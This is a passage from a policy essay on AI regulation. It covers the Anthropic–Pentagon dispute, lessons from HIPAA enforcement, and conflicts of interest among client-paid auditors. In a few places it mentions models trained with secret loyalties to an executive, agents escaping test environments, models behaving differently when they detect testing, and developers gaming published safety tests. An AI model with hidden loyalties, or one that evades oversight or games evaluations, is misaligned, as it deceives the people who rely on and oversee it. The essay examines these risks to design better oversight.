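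The Foundation's position is weak on timing, because Congress hasn't passed such a law and Trump could veto one. Until Congress does, a supplier's refusal may be the only obstacle, however flimsy. The public also learned from the refusal what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, which a quiet sale wouldn't have revealed. So it is possible to support both the refusal and a law, as long as nobody mistakes the refusal for a permanent solution.

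### From "the state may misuse AI" to "the state should not regulate it"

The risk of governments misusing AI is real, but it justifies opposing regulation only if regulation would make misuse easier and would increase that danger by more than it reduces others.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a government can put pressure on an AI company without regulating AI. The United States had no federal statute on frontier AI when Hegseth issued his deadline. He relied on the Pentagon's buying power, two procurement laws and a threat to invoke a 1950 law. Repealing every state AI law would have left all of these in place.

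Opponents of regulation can fairly reply that a licensing law would have made the threat much worse. Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business and still sell to banks and hospitals. If it had also needed a federal license to release its next model, an administration that wanted "all lawful uses" could have delayed the license without posting anything on social media. Anthropic would then have had to prove that the official reasons were a pretext, with much weaker evidence than the posts and memos Lin had.

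The reply works as an argument against licenses, but not against every kind of rule. Some people who want regulation evidently see the difference. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's law on licensed auditors, and Dean Ball, whose idea it developed, joined a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They would let government approve AI auditors without letting it punish a developer for its contract terms.

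Fear of concentrated power is also a reason to regulate companies. Of the dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, secret loyalties are probably the easiest for a developer's own staff to create, because they control the training. A chief executive could train a model that the army, the police and the tax office all use to be secretly loyal to him, or to a politician who paid him. If no outsider is allowed to examine the training, nobody outside the company is likely to discover the loyalty in time.

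This is close to what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. Its lawyers argued that the company could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivering it. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had done so or planned to. The general worry is still reasonable, but it applies equally to the vendors that accepted the Pentagon's terms, since a company that agrees to "all lawful uses" could also hide something in its model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each version of Claude before they use it. Independent checks of how developers train their models would address the problem better than a label attached to one company after an argument.

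Leaving AI unregulated would therefore protect people from a politicized licensing office, but it would do little to protect them from a government that buys AI and nothing to protect them from a developer that wants power for itself.

### Which powers add to the danger

A regulatory power is dangerous in this respect if it lets officials control the AI itself or ruin those who won't supply it.

| Power | How a government could abuse it | How much it adds to the danger |
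|---|---|---|
| Requiring developers to publish safety information | Prosecute a critic for a paperwork error | Little |
| Inspecting developers | Search a critic's records, or copy a model's weights | Some, depending on what inspectors can take away |
| Early access to unreleased models | Use a new ability before anyone else has it or can defend against it | Some now, and more if each model is far better than the last |
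| Licensing or suspending models | Threaten a developer's whole business | A lot |
| Requisitioning models, or ordering developers to remove refusals | Obtain an obedient AI directly | The most |

Requiring developers to publish what their models can do adds little to the danger of a coup and may reduce it. Legislators, judges, journalists and rival companies get the same information as the president, which makes it harder for a small group to keep a powerful ability to itself. Confidential reports to an agency are slightly riskier, since officials may learn of abilities that the public doesn't know exist. Sending copies to legislators from both parties would reduce that risk.

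California's $1 million maximum fine does little to deter a rich developer, but it is also too small for a governor to use as a threat. A fine large enough to change a rich company's decision about safety could also be used to pressure it into assisting with surveillance, and no statute can be worded to prevent that entirely. Legislators can reduce the risk by having a court impose the largest penalties, and only for violations that the law describes precisely.

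Early access, such as the month that the June 2026 order asks for, seems less dangerous than a license, and it is harmless if the government only tests the models. But during that month, officials may be able to find software flaws that nobody else outside the company can. The order would be safer if it limited access to testers and kept the models away from the agencies that conduct surveillance and cyberattacks.

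Some dangerous government powers may still be worth having. If a model could help kill thousands of people, the state has to be able to stop its release. The usual safeguard is a set of required procedures, and Section 3252 already had several. Hegseth had to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and explain his decision to Congress. He announced the designation before that process had begun. The record did not show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, and the Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors.

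Procedures are a weak check if an official can skip them whenever he has already decided. They helped Anthropic win in San Francisco, but according to Anthropic's petition, the majority in Washington excused the procedural shortfalls under the other statute because following the process would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

A licensing law could avoid this by requiring a judge's approval before an order against a developer takes effect. Officials could act alone in an emergency, but their order would lapse after a few days unless a court extended it. This would sometimes leave a dangerous model available too long, particularly if a judge had trouble following the evidence. But an official who wanted to punish a developer would have to persuade a judge, whom he couldn't fire.

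## Whether health-data compliance has reduced harm, and what carries over to AI

Giving officials power over AI developers is worth the risk only if it makes people safer. Health data is a good place to check whether compliance rules do that, because HHS issued the HIPAA Security Rule in 2003 and has collected breach reports since 2009. There is little evidence that HIPAA has made breaches less common. But HHS has enforced the rules weakly, so HIPAA's results are a poor guide to what a well-enforced AI law could achieve.

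### Why rising breach counts don't settle it

By January 2025, breaches affecting at least 500 people had doubled since 2018. Those involving ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had risen by 264%, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG’s Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss*. The number of people affected each year depends heavily on a few enormous breaches. One at the insurer Anthem in 2015 exposed 78.8 million records, and one at Change Healthcare in 2024 affected 192.7 million people. A year without a breach this large can look like a great success even if hospitals are no safer.

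Healthcare Innovation's *OIG* reported that HHS's inspector general, who audits the department, thought the increase raised the question of whether the department's enforcement was working. That is a fair question, but no one can answer it from the breach counts, because they leave out failed attacks. Suppose criminals attack 1,000 hospitals in one year and get into 100 of them. A few years later they attack 3,000 and get into 200. Breaches have doubled, yet the hospitals now stop 93% of attacks instead of 90%. HHS can't calculate this percentage because hospitals don't have to report failed attacks to it.

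Better security can also raise the count, because a hospital that starts monitoring its network may discover thefts it would have missed. Electronic records also make larger thefts possible, because a thief can copy a million files without having to carry paper out of the building.

A falling count wouldn't prove that HIPAA worked, either. The rules took effect nationwide, so there is no large group of similar American hospitals not subject to them to use as a comparison.

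### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, passes bills and payments between health-care providers and insurers. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to log in to one of its remote-access systems. The system lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Nebraska's attorney general says the password belonged to a low-level customer-support employee and had been posted in a chat group known for selling stolen logins. He also says the intruders were inside the network for nine days before the company noticed them, which happened only when they locked its files.

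UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom to have the stolen data deleted. The ransomware group kept the money without paying the hacker who carried out the attack. The hacker still had a copy of the data and took it to another group, which demanded a second ransom.

The theft was only part of the harm. Nebraska alleges in its lawsuit that systems for processing payments and claims were down for about two months, which delayed care and left some patients without essential medicines. Many doctors couldn't bill for their work, and UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion to keep them going. The figure of 192.7 million includes none of this because it counts only people whose information was involved.

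The Security Rule doesn't specifically require multi-factor authentication, although HHS has proposed adding it. The rule already requires a risk analysis, and a competent one should have identified a remote login protected only by a password. So either Change Healthcare neglected its risk analysis, which stricter enforcement would help prevent, or it did one that missed an obvious danger, in which case the rule should be more specific.

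HHS opened investigations of Change Healthcare and UnitedHealth. According to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*, Change Healthcare filed its breach report on July 19, 2024, almost five months after it discovered the attack. The report listed 500 people as affected, which was a placeholder. HHS had announced no findings by January 2025, and The HIPAA Journal's later updates include none.

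The lawsuits have moved slowly too. A judge has allowed Nebraska's case to proceed, and a federal court in Minnesota is handling dozens of others from patients and providers. Hughes (2026) reported in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* that two shareholder groups have also sued, claiming that UnitedHealth ignored security lapses before the attack.

### Small payments, years later

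OCR, the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, took its 21st ransomware enforcement action in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Delayed Notification Of Cyberattacks May Trigger HIPAA Breach Notification Rule*. The case concerned OSF Healthcare, which took more than five months to notify patients of an attack. The table compares it with three settlements: a health plan's (National Law Review, *HHS Restructuring and New Enforcement Signal Increased Focus on Privacy*, 2026), a genetic-testing company's (Legal 500, *OCR Settles HIPAA Security Rule Violations For $700K*, 2026), and a medical IT company's with three states (Woolston, *Medical IT Co. Makes Data Breach Deal With Conn., Mich., NJ*, 2026).

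| Who paid? | When was the incident? | When did they settle? | People affected | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSF Healthcare | April 2021 | July 2026 | 53,907 | $552,250 | $10.24 |
| Star Group's health plan | October 2021 | April 2026 | 9,316 | $245,000 | $26.30 |
| A genetic-testing company | January 2020 | By November 2026 | 225,370 | $700,000 | $3.11 |
| Medical IT companies (state settlement) | March 2023 | November 2026 | 13.3 million | Up to $10 million | Up to $0.75 |

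Besides paying, the organization in each of the three federal cases had to follow a corrective plan for two years. States can also require changes. The testing company Labcorp agreed to pay 44 attorneys general about $2.3 million over a breach at a debt collector it had hired, and had to set up a program for checking its vendors, according to Legal 500's *Labcorp Reaches $2.3M Settlement With 44 Attorneys General* (2026). But that breach became public in 2019. An executive deciding this year whether to pay for better security may have left the company before any penalty is imposed.

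Other hospitals also learn little from these cases, though they need to know how an attack happened to avoid the same one. In October 2026, OCR settled with Lehigh Valley Health Network over a 2023 ransomware attack. Fisher (2026) complained in *Ransomware Fallout* that the agreement, "as usual," contained only the bare minimum of facts.

OCR could find problems earlier through audits, but it has done few, and those were very narrow. In 2016 and 2017 it audited 166 health-care organizations and 41 vendors, according to HHS. *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*, a report by the HHS inspector general, found that the audits covered only 8 of HIPAA's 180 requirements. Two of the eight came from the Security Rule, and both concerned how organizations analyze and manage risk. None dealt with physical or technical safeguards, so these audits would not have tested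 whether a remote login required a second proof of identity.

OCR also did little about the problems it found. It identified serious compliance issues at 70 organizations and completed further reviews of three, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OCR missed opportunities to prevent health information breaches*. By July 2026, the inspector general had accepted that OCR had carried out three of the report's four recommendations, including one to audit technical safeguards. The fourth was to make sure that organizations corrected their problems promptly, and the inspector general closed it as unimplemented.

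The government barely checked whether organizations followed most of HIPAA's detailed rules, so we can't conclude from its history that such rules are unable to prevent breaches. An AI law might have the same problem if legislators write its duties carefully but give the regulator too few inspectors.

### Hospitals that comply on paper

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2014) studied 2,386 health-care organizations using data from 2005 to 2009. They compared how security investments made before a breach and those made in response to one affected the rate of later breaches. They found that organizations that invested early had fewer failures and got more for their money, but that early investment helped less when it came from outside pressure, such as regulation.

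The study doesn't show that mandates fail. An organization that invests voluntarily probably has managers who care about security, and those managers would also train staff and fix problems faster. A careless hospital that buys the same software because the law requires it would lack such managers, but it may still be safer than it would have been without the software. The data also end in 2009, before HHS could penalize vendors directly.

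Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, studied the difference between buying security tools and using them well. They followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted how many of ten kinds of security technology, such as encryption and intrusion detection, each one had. Hospitals with more of these tools had slightly more breaches, although the researchers had expected fewer. Attackers may see the tools as a sign that a hospital has valuable data, or the tools may help hospitals notice breaches.

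Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. They interpreted one group as "substantive" adopters, which had made technology part of their daily work, and the other as "symbolic" adopters, which had installed it mainly to look responsible. In 2006 the symbolic group's estimated yearly chance of a breach was 1.5 percentage points higher than the substantive group's, and by 2013 it was about 38 points higher.

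That is a huge gap, but the researchers did not observe how seriously each hospital took security. The model grouped hospitals by their breaches, and the researchers inferred each group's attitude from the kinds of hospital in it. Symbolic adopters were more likely to be small, old, for-profit or religious, and less likely to be teaching hospitals. A small hospital with old computers might have more breaches even if its staff were conscientious.

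If the model is roughly right, the troubled group must also have been small. Only about 2% of hospitals had a breach in 2013, so no more than about one in 18 could have had a risk 38 percentage points higher than the rest. A regulator who could identify those hospitals might prevent more breaches by inspecting them closely than by sending every hospital another form.

Kwon and Johnson's *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013) found something similar in a smaller sample of 243 hospitals. Among those with well-developed security operations, a breach made compliance worse, but better compliance had no effect on actual security. Hospitals that already run security well may gain little from following a list of basic requirements.

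### Whether a certificate helps

A federal program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records provides the best test of a formal declaration of compliance. Hospitals had to attest that they met standards that included protecting patients' information. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, and compared how their breaches changed. This is much better than comparing all attesting hospitals with all the others, though it can't account for differences missing from the data, such as an unusually good head of security.

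*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) reported that attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and fell later, perhaps because people needed time to learn the new systems. Attestation had no apparent effect on deliberate data theft by employees. So attestation can be followed by some improvement, but the benefit depends on the type of threat, and a hospital has to keep working on security after it attests.

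HITRUST, the private organization that certifies companies' handling of health data, says that fewer than 1% of the systems it certifies report a breach in a year. But HITRUST sells the certificates, and the figure doesn't show that certification prevented any breaches.

The problem is selection, since the companies that apply for certification may already be more careful. Suppose careful companies have a 0.5% chance of a breach each year, careless ones have a 3% chance, and certification changes neither. If all the careful companies and none of the careless ones get certified, the certified companies will have one-sixth the breach rate of the others, even though certification prevented no breaches. The certificate would still help a hospital choose a careful vendor, but a government that required careless companies to get certified would not lower their 3% risk.

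Comparing HITRUST's figure with the 2% of hospitals that had a breach in 2013 would also be misleading. HITRUST often certifies a particular system, while a hospital can have a breach anywhere, including in an uncertified system.

### Countable breaches and rare catastrophes

Health-data breaches are frequent enough for researchers to look for patterns in them. The worst harms feared from frontier AI may never have happened before, and a long period without one is weak evidence of safety. Suppose five developers each go ten years without causing a catastrophe, for a total of 50 developer-years. If each developer had a 6% chance of causing one every year, there would still be almost a 5% chance of that clean record. Few people would accept a 6% annual risk, yet the record wouldn't rule it out with much confidence.

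Health data can also involve rare but very large harms. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare affected more than twice as many people as any earlier breach, and no one could have estimated from years of ordinary breach counts how much harm a single weak login there could do.

HIPAA's duty to report breaches carries over well to AI, and may be the most useful part of the law to copy. Kwon and Johnson chose health care for their 2014 study partly because the law made organizations disclose breaches. Researchers can't study AI incidents that developers keep private.

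An AI reporting law needs to include near misses, such as an agent that escapes a test environment but causes no damage. Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal a faulty safeguard in time to fix it, but California's law excludes many of them.

The law also has to define what counts as one incident. Angst and colleagues found 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, whereas Kwon and Johnson had found 234 in the same databases. Angst and colleagues attributed much of the difference to having counted a breach at a health system as a breach at every hospital in it. AI incidents raise the same problem. If 700 copies of an agent attack one company, one regulator could record 700 incidents and another only one, and the two would publish very different trends.

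### Known controls and unsettled science

The control missing at Change Healthcare, multi-factor authentication, was well known and easy to describe, and a regulator can require it and check for it. Nobody has an equally dependable way to keep an AI agent within its instructions, so a fixed checklist for that would soon go out of date.

But many of the precautions a frontier developer needs are ordinary computer security, such as protecting its model's weights from theft, limiting what experimental agents can reach on the internet, and keeping logs that the agents can't alter. Legislators could reasonably require these now, in specific terms. HIPAA let each organization decide whether encryption was reasonable, and HHS has spent years trying to replace that discretion with a firm requirement.

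Where methods are still unsettled, a law can require developers to test their models and disclose the results without certifying that any method works. A certificate would do harm if it persuaded customers that the problem had been solved.

The hospital studies also suggest that a regulator shouldn't give a developer much credit for the number of safeguards it has. A company could have ten monitoring tools and nobody reading the alerts. A regulator would learn more by having an outsider release a badly behaved agent into a sealed copy of the developer's system and measuring how long the staff take to notice.

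### Models that change within months

*HIPAA Was Built for an Analog Era, Healthcare AI Has Outgrown It*, by Simon Kos in MedCity News, argues that HIPAA changes slowly while AI changes every week. Kos is the chief medical officer of Heidi, which sells AI to health-care providers, and he wants continuous monitoring to replace one-time audits. Careful vendors like his could gain from such a rule, but the argument is sound, because an auditor who approves a model in January may know very little about its replacement in June.

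Slow enforcement would be an even bigger problem. OCR settled with OSF Healthcare almost five years after OSF reported its breach. If an AI regulator took that long, the developer would probably have retired the model years earlier, and the engineers who built it might have left. A regulator needs the power to demand a correction within days or weeks, even if deciding on a fine takes much longer.

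HIPAA's requirement to repeat the risk analysis when systems change is easy to adapt to AI. A similar rule could require developers to repeat their tests whenever they substantially retrain a model, give it new tools or let it work for longer without supervision. Deciding which changes are big enough to require new tests is hard, because developers adjust their models constantly.

Some safeguards also take time to work. Angst and colleagues found that even hospitals that used technology well needed at least a year before their risk of a breach leveled off. If AI developers learn at a similar pace, rules that focus on each new model will miss important safeguards, such as a developer's ability to contain its agents, investigate failures and listen to worried staff. These abilities should last from one model to the next, so an auditor can usefully study the company over several years as well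 as test each model.

### A few developers instead of thousands of hospitals

HHS supervises thousands of hospitals, along with their insurers and vendors, which is one reason it audits so few of them. A frontier AI regulator with 100 good inspectors could assign 20 to each of five developers and keep them there all year. The failure to follow up on HIPAA audits should worry legislators, but an AI regulator could avoid it much more easily because it would have so few companies to watch.

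Frontier developers also have far more money than a rural hospital that can't afford a security team, so lack of money wouldn't explain symbolic compliance among them, though other explanations remain. For-profit hospitals were much more likely than nonprofit ones to fall into the symbolic group, as Angst and colleagues had predicted on the grounds that owners want quick returns. AI developers under pressure to release a model before their rivals have a similar reason to do the minimum.

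The small number of frontier AI developers makes it harder to learn whether the rules work. A researcher studying hospitals can match similar ones and compare them, because there are thousands. If there are only five developers, one company's bad year can change the result, and there may be no comparable company that the rules don't cover.

### How to tell whether AI compliance lowers harm

The simplest evidence would be the rate of incidents before and after a mandate. It has to be a rate because AI use is growing quickly. Suppose developers report 40 unauthorized intrusions by their agents in the year before a law and 60 in the year after, while the hours those agents work rise from 10 million to 30 million. The number of intrusions rose, but the rate fell from four per million hours to two.

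Incident reporting has to begin well before the other duties. If developers must start reporting incidents and hiring auditors on the same day, the number of known incidents will probably jump, and nobody will be able to tell whether the audits helped. Illinois happens to avoid this because its reporting duty begins a year before its audits.

The comparison will still be messy. The companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, so 2027 won't be a year without audits. California can't serve as a comparison for Illinois either, because the same developers offer the same models in both states.

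Random inspections would give a clearer answer. Suppose five developers each have 20 important safeguards, and a regulator picks 50 of the 100 at random and inspects them thoroughly. A year later, independent testers attack all 100 without knowing which ones the regulator inspected. If they defeat 20 of the uninspected safeguards and only 10 of the inspected ones, the inspections probably helped. A developer might improve all its safeguards because it doesn't know which ones the regulator will choose. That would be good for the public, but the comparison would miss some of the benefit of inspections.

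AI also allows an experiment that isn't possible with hospitals, because nobody can run the same hospital through 2024 both with and without multi-factor authentication. A developer can give the same model the same 1,000 tasks in a sealed environment, with a required safeguard on and then off, and count how often the model does something it shouldn't. If the safeguard makes no difference, the regulator can drop the requirement before every developer spends money on it. The model might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, so the regulator would also have to compare the results with incidents in ordinary use.

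## Whether auditors paid by their clients can be trusted

An audit rule reduces harm only if auditors report the faults they find. Under most proposals for frontier AI, the developer would choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor that reports a serious fault could lose a client. Accounting, finance, health care and pollution control all have this conflict of interest, and researchers have tested a way to remove it in one Indian state.

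### What leniency is worth to an auditor

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer can't reliably contain its experimental agents. If the auditor reports this, the developer will hire someone else, and the auditor will lose a $2 million fee. If the auditor writes a favorable report, it keeps the fee but runs a 5% chance of the truth coming out and costing it $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected cost is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, so the auditor gains $1 million on average by writing the favorable report.

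Few auditors would make this calculation openly. They are more likely to give the client the benefit of the doubt on a close question, or to agree not to examine part of the system. The table shows how three changes would affect the result.

| | Fee won by leniency | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Average result of leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays | $2 million | 5% | $20 million | Gain of $1 million |
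| Inspectors recheck one audit in five | $2 million | 20% | $20 million | Loss of $2 million |
| The penalty is larger | $2 million | 5% | $50 million | Loss of $500,000 |
| Someone else chooses and pays | Nothing | 5% | $20 million | Loss of $1 million |

Rechecks and penalties work only on an auditor with enough to lose. A firm worth $5 million that faces a $20 million penalty can lose only $5 million, so even a 20% chance of exposure costs it $1 million on average, less than the $2 million fee it keeps by being lenient. Taking the choice of auditor away from the client works on this firm too, because it no longer gains from leniency unless the developer bribes it.

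Defenders of client-paid auditing reply that a good reputation is worth far more to an auditor than one fee. A-LIGN (2026), an audit firm, surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders and reported that 60% of their organizations would change auditors to get a better final report. But A-LIGN has an interest in customers paying for quality, and a "better" report isn't necessarily a stricter one. A client may want a report that is clearer, or one that its own customers accept without asking questions.

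Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest accounting firms, had a valuable reputation to protect. It earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, and collapsed in 2002 after Enron's fraud came out. By being lenient with Enron, the firm as a whole risked far more than it stood to gain. But the partners who handled Enron depended heavily on that one client, while everyone at the firm shared the loss.

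Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies. The companies still pay their auditors. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports that the board found audit quality kept improving at a broad range of the firms it inspected in 2025. The board is judging a system it oversees, but this is some evidence that regular inspection can make client-paid auditing more reliable.

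### The rating agencies before 2008

Critics of client-paid auditing most often cite the credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the borrowers have paid most of the agencies' fees. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and could take each bundle to whichever agency offered the best grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of those securities later lost it.

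The conflict of interest was only one cause. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. But an agency that became more cautious would have lost business to its competitors. A small number of banks put together most of these securities, so losing even one as a client was expensive. An auditor that worked for one of five frontier developers would be in a similar position.

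In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 to take the choice away from the banks and have a public board assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. The final law instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve is a startup that sells software for passing SOC 2, HIPAA and other compliance checks quickly. On March 18, 2026, an anonymous writer accused it of generating fraudulent audit reports, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The writer, DeepDelver, claims in *Delve* (2026) to work for one of the company's clients and to have compared notes with people at other clients.

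DeepDelver mainly alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, then sent them to audit firms that signed without checking. SOC 2's independence rules forbid this, because whoever helps a company set up its controls can't also judge them. DeepDelver also says that Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and let clients publish a page advertising their security before doing any of the work.

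Much of the evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet containing hundreds of client reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis that found nearly identical boilerplate in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The auditor's conclusions were worded identically in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word.

Similar wording proves little by itself, since accountants use standard phrases in their opinions. A more serious allegation is that the conclusions existed before clients had finished their compliance work. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, likens this to fabricating an auditor's judgment. Using a standard template couldn't justify a verdict on controls that nobody had tested yet.

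The 494 reports are about SOC 2. On HIPAA, DeepDelver says Delve approved the writer's company even though a few of its laptops couldn't encrypt their disks. This doesn't prove a violation, because HIPAA doesn't always require encryption. But a company that had merely accepted ready-made forms probably wouldn't have done the analysis needed to justify not encrypting.

Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS, the company says that independent auditors issue the reports, clients can choose their own auditors, and the supposedly fake evidence consists of standard templates. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blamed "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context," according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

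Some facts are no longer in dispute. By early April, Delve had parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it, and Y Combinator had removed it from its directory. According to Infinity Compliance, Kaushik apologized for gaps in the company's operations during rapid growth and announced a new network of auditors and free repeat audits for every customer. Delve also said that a malicious actor posing as a customer had breached its systems. None of this establishes that anyone fabricated a report, and without a finding from a court or regulator, the fraud claim is still an allegation. In May, Mondaq's law-firm commentary *The Delve Scandal* still described the claims as disputed and the situation as unfolding.

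Delve's business also shows how a middleman can worsen the conflict of interest that arises when clients pay their auditors. DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's clients had used one of two audit firms in the previous six months. If that is roughly right, a strict auditor risked losing Delve's referrals as well as a single client's fee. Clients had little reason to demand strictness either. DeepDelver's company bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000 and knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it didn't have time to rewrite them.

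Oliver points out that only licensed accounting firms can issue SOC 2 reports. If the allegations are true, licensing didn't prevent the fraud, and the public learned of it from a leak and unhappy clients. A state that licenses AI auditors should therefore plan to repeat some of their work.

### Records software and a predictable test

An honest auditor can also miss a fault that its client hides. eClinicalWorks sells electronic records software to doctors. A federal program paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records but required them to use certified software, so a vendor needed a certificate to compete. Vendors paid private organizations authorized by the government to test their software. California and Connecticut are now setting up a similar arrangement for AI.

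The Justice Department alleged that eClinicalWorks had cheated on its certification test. Certified software was supposed to retrieve the standard code for any drug from a complete database, but the company allegedly typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its program. The department also alleged that the software didn't reliably record orders for scans or check for dangerous drug interactions.

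In May 2017, eClinicalWorks, its founders and three employees agreed to pay a total of about $155 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The company also had to let an outside organization oversee the quality of its software for five years.

The Justice Department said eClinicalWorks had concealed the problem from its certifier, so changing who paid the certifier might not have helped. The company allegedly exploited a test whose contents it could predict. An AI developer could do the same by training its model to refuse the dangerous questions in a published test but not similar ones. Auditors therefore need questions the developer hasn't seen, and need to check the model again after customers start using it.

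Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, exposed the problem by suing on the government's behalf and received about $30 million of the settlement. A reward that large could greatly raise the 5% chance of exposure in the earlier example. But Delaney qualified for it only because the case involved false claims for federal money. An employee who exposed a misleading AI audit wouldn't qualify unless the developer had also cheated the government.

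### Private accreditors and state inspectors

American hospitals allow a comparison between private and public inspectors. To treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, a hospital must meet federal safety conditions. It can pay a government-approved private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, to check that it does, or a state agency can inspect it.

In a 2018 study in the medical journal BMJ, *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 hospitals under state review. The sample included about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or older.

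| | Accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only two differences were statistically significant by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Accredited hospitals had lower medical readmission rates, and state-reviewed hospitals got better ratings from patients. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those that used other private accreditors.

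These results don't show that private accreditors are worse than public inspectors, but they give patients little reason to look for a certificate. They also can't isolate the effect of payment, because the two groups of hospitals differed in other ways, such as size and location. And because every hospital in the study was inspected, the results can't show what would happen without inspections.

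Repeating an inspection is a more direct way to judge the inspector. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, examined state agencies' reinspections of 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. The state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Joint Commission had missed serious deficiencies at 123 of those. The figures are old, and some conditions may have changed between the two visits.

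### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report the results to the state pollution board. The factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment in which they worked with the board to change this arrangement for some factories and not others.

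The experimenters randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other group, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover a proper audit. Other engineers then rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings at the same factories. In the second year, the centrally paid auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

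Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where a factory would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

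The factories in the reformed group also polluted less. Their emissions fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest reduction relative to how much factories typically differ from the average. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. In 2015, Gujarat's pollution board adopted random assignment for its audits.

The experiment is much better evidence on the client-pays conflict than the hospital study, because the researchers chose at random which factories got the new arrangement. But it doesn't show which change mattered most, since they introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and rechecks together. In the earlier calculation, either random assignment or rechecks alone would be enough, but real auditors might find ways around one of them.

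Two conditions in Gujarat would also be hard to reproduce for AI. Engineers have an established method for measuring the dust from a smokestack, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether an AI agent will stay within its instructions. The pollution board could close a factory that broke the rules, so the factory had a reason to respond to an honest report. An honest AI audit might change much less if no one could act on it.

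### Who may audit a frontier developer

The White House accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't specify who qualifies, according to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method. Some of the White House's 2023 commitments likewise called for outside oversight without detailing who would provide it, according to AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023).

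Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, wants minimum qualifications for AI auditors, published methods and independent reviews of their work. She also wants auditors to disclose any business relationship with a developer before they start, such as having helped design the safety controls they will judge. She warns that a developer could push an auditor to narrow its findings, and says auditors need the freedom to report bad news.

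Patrick Sullivan, a vice president at A-LIGN, also wants rules for AI auditors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), he argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. This is the $2 million problem from the point of view of the honest auditor, who loses the fee to a more lenient competitor.

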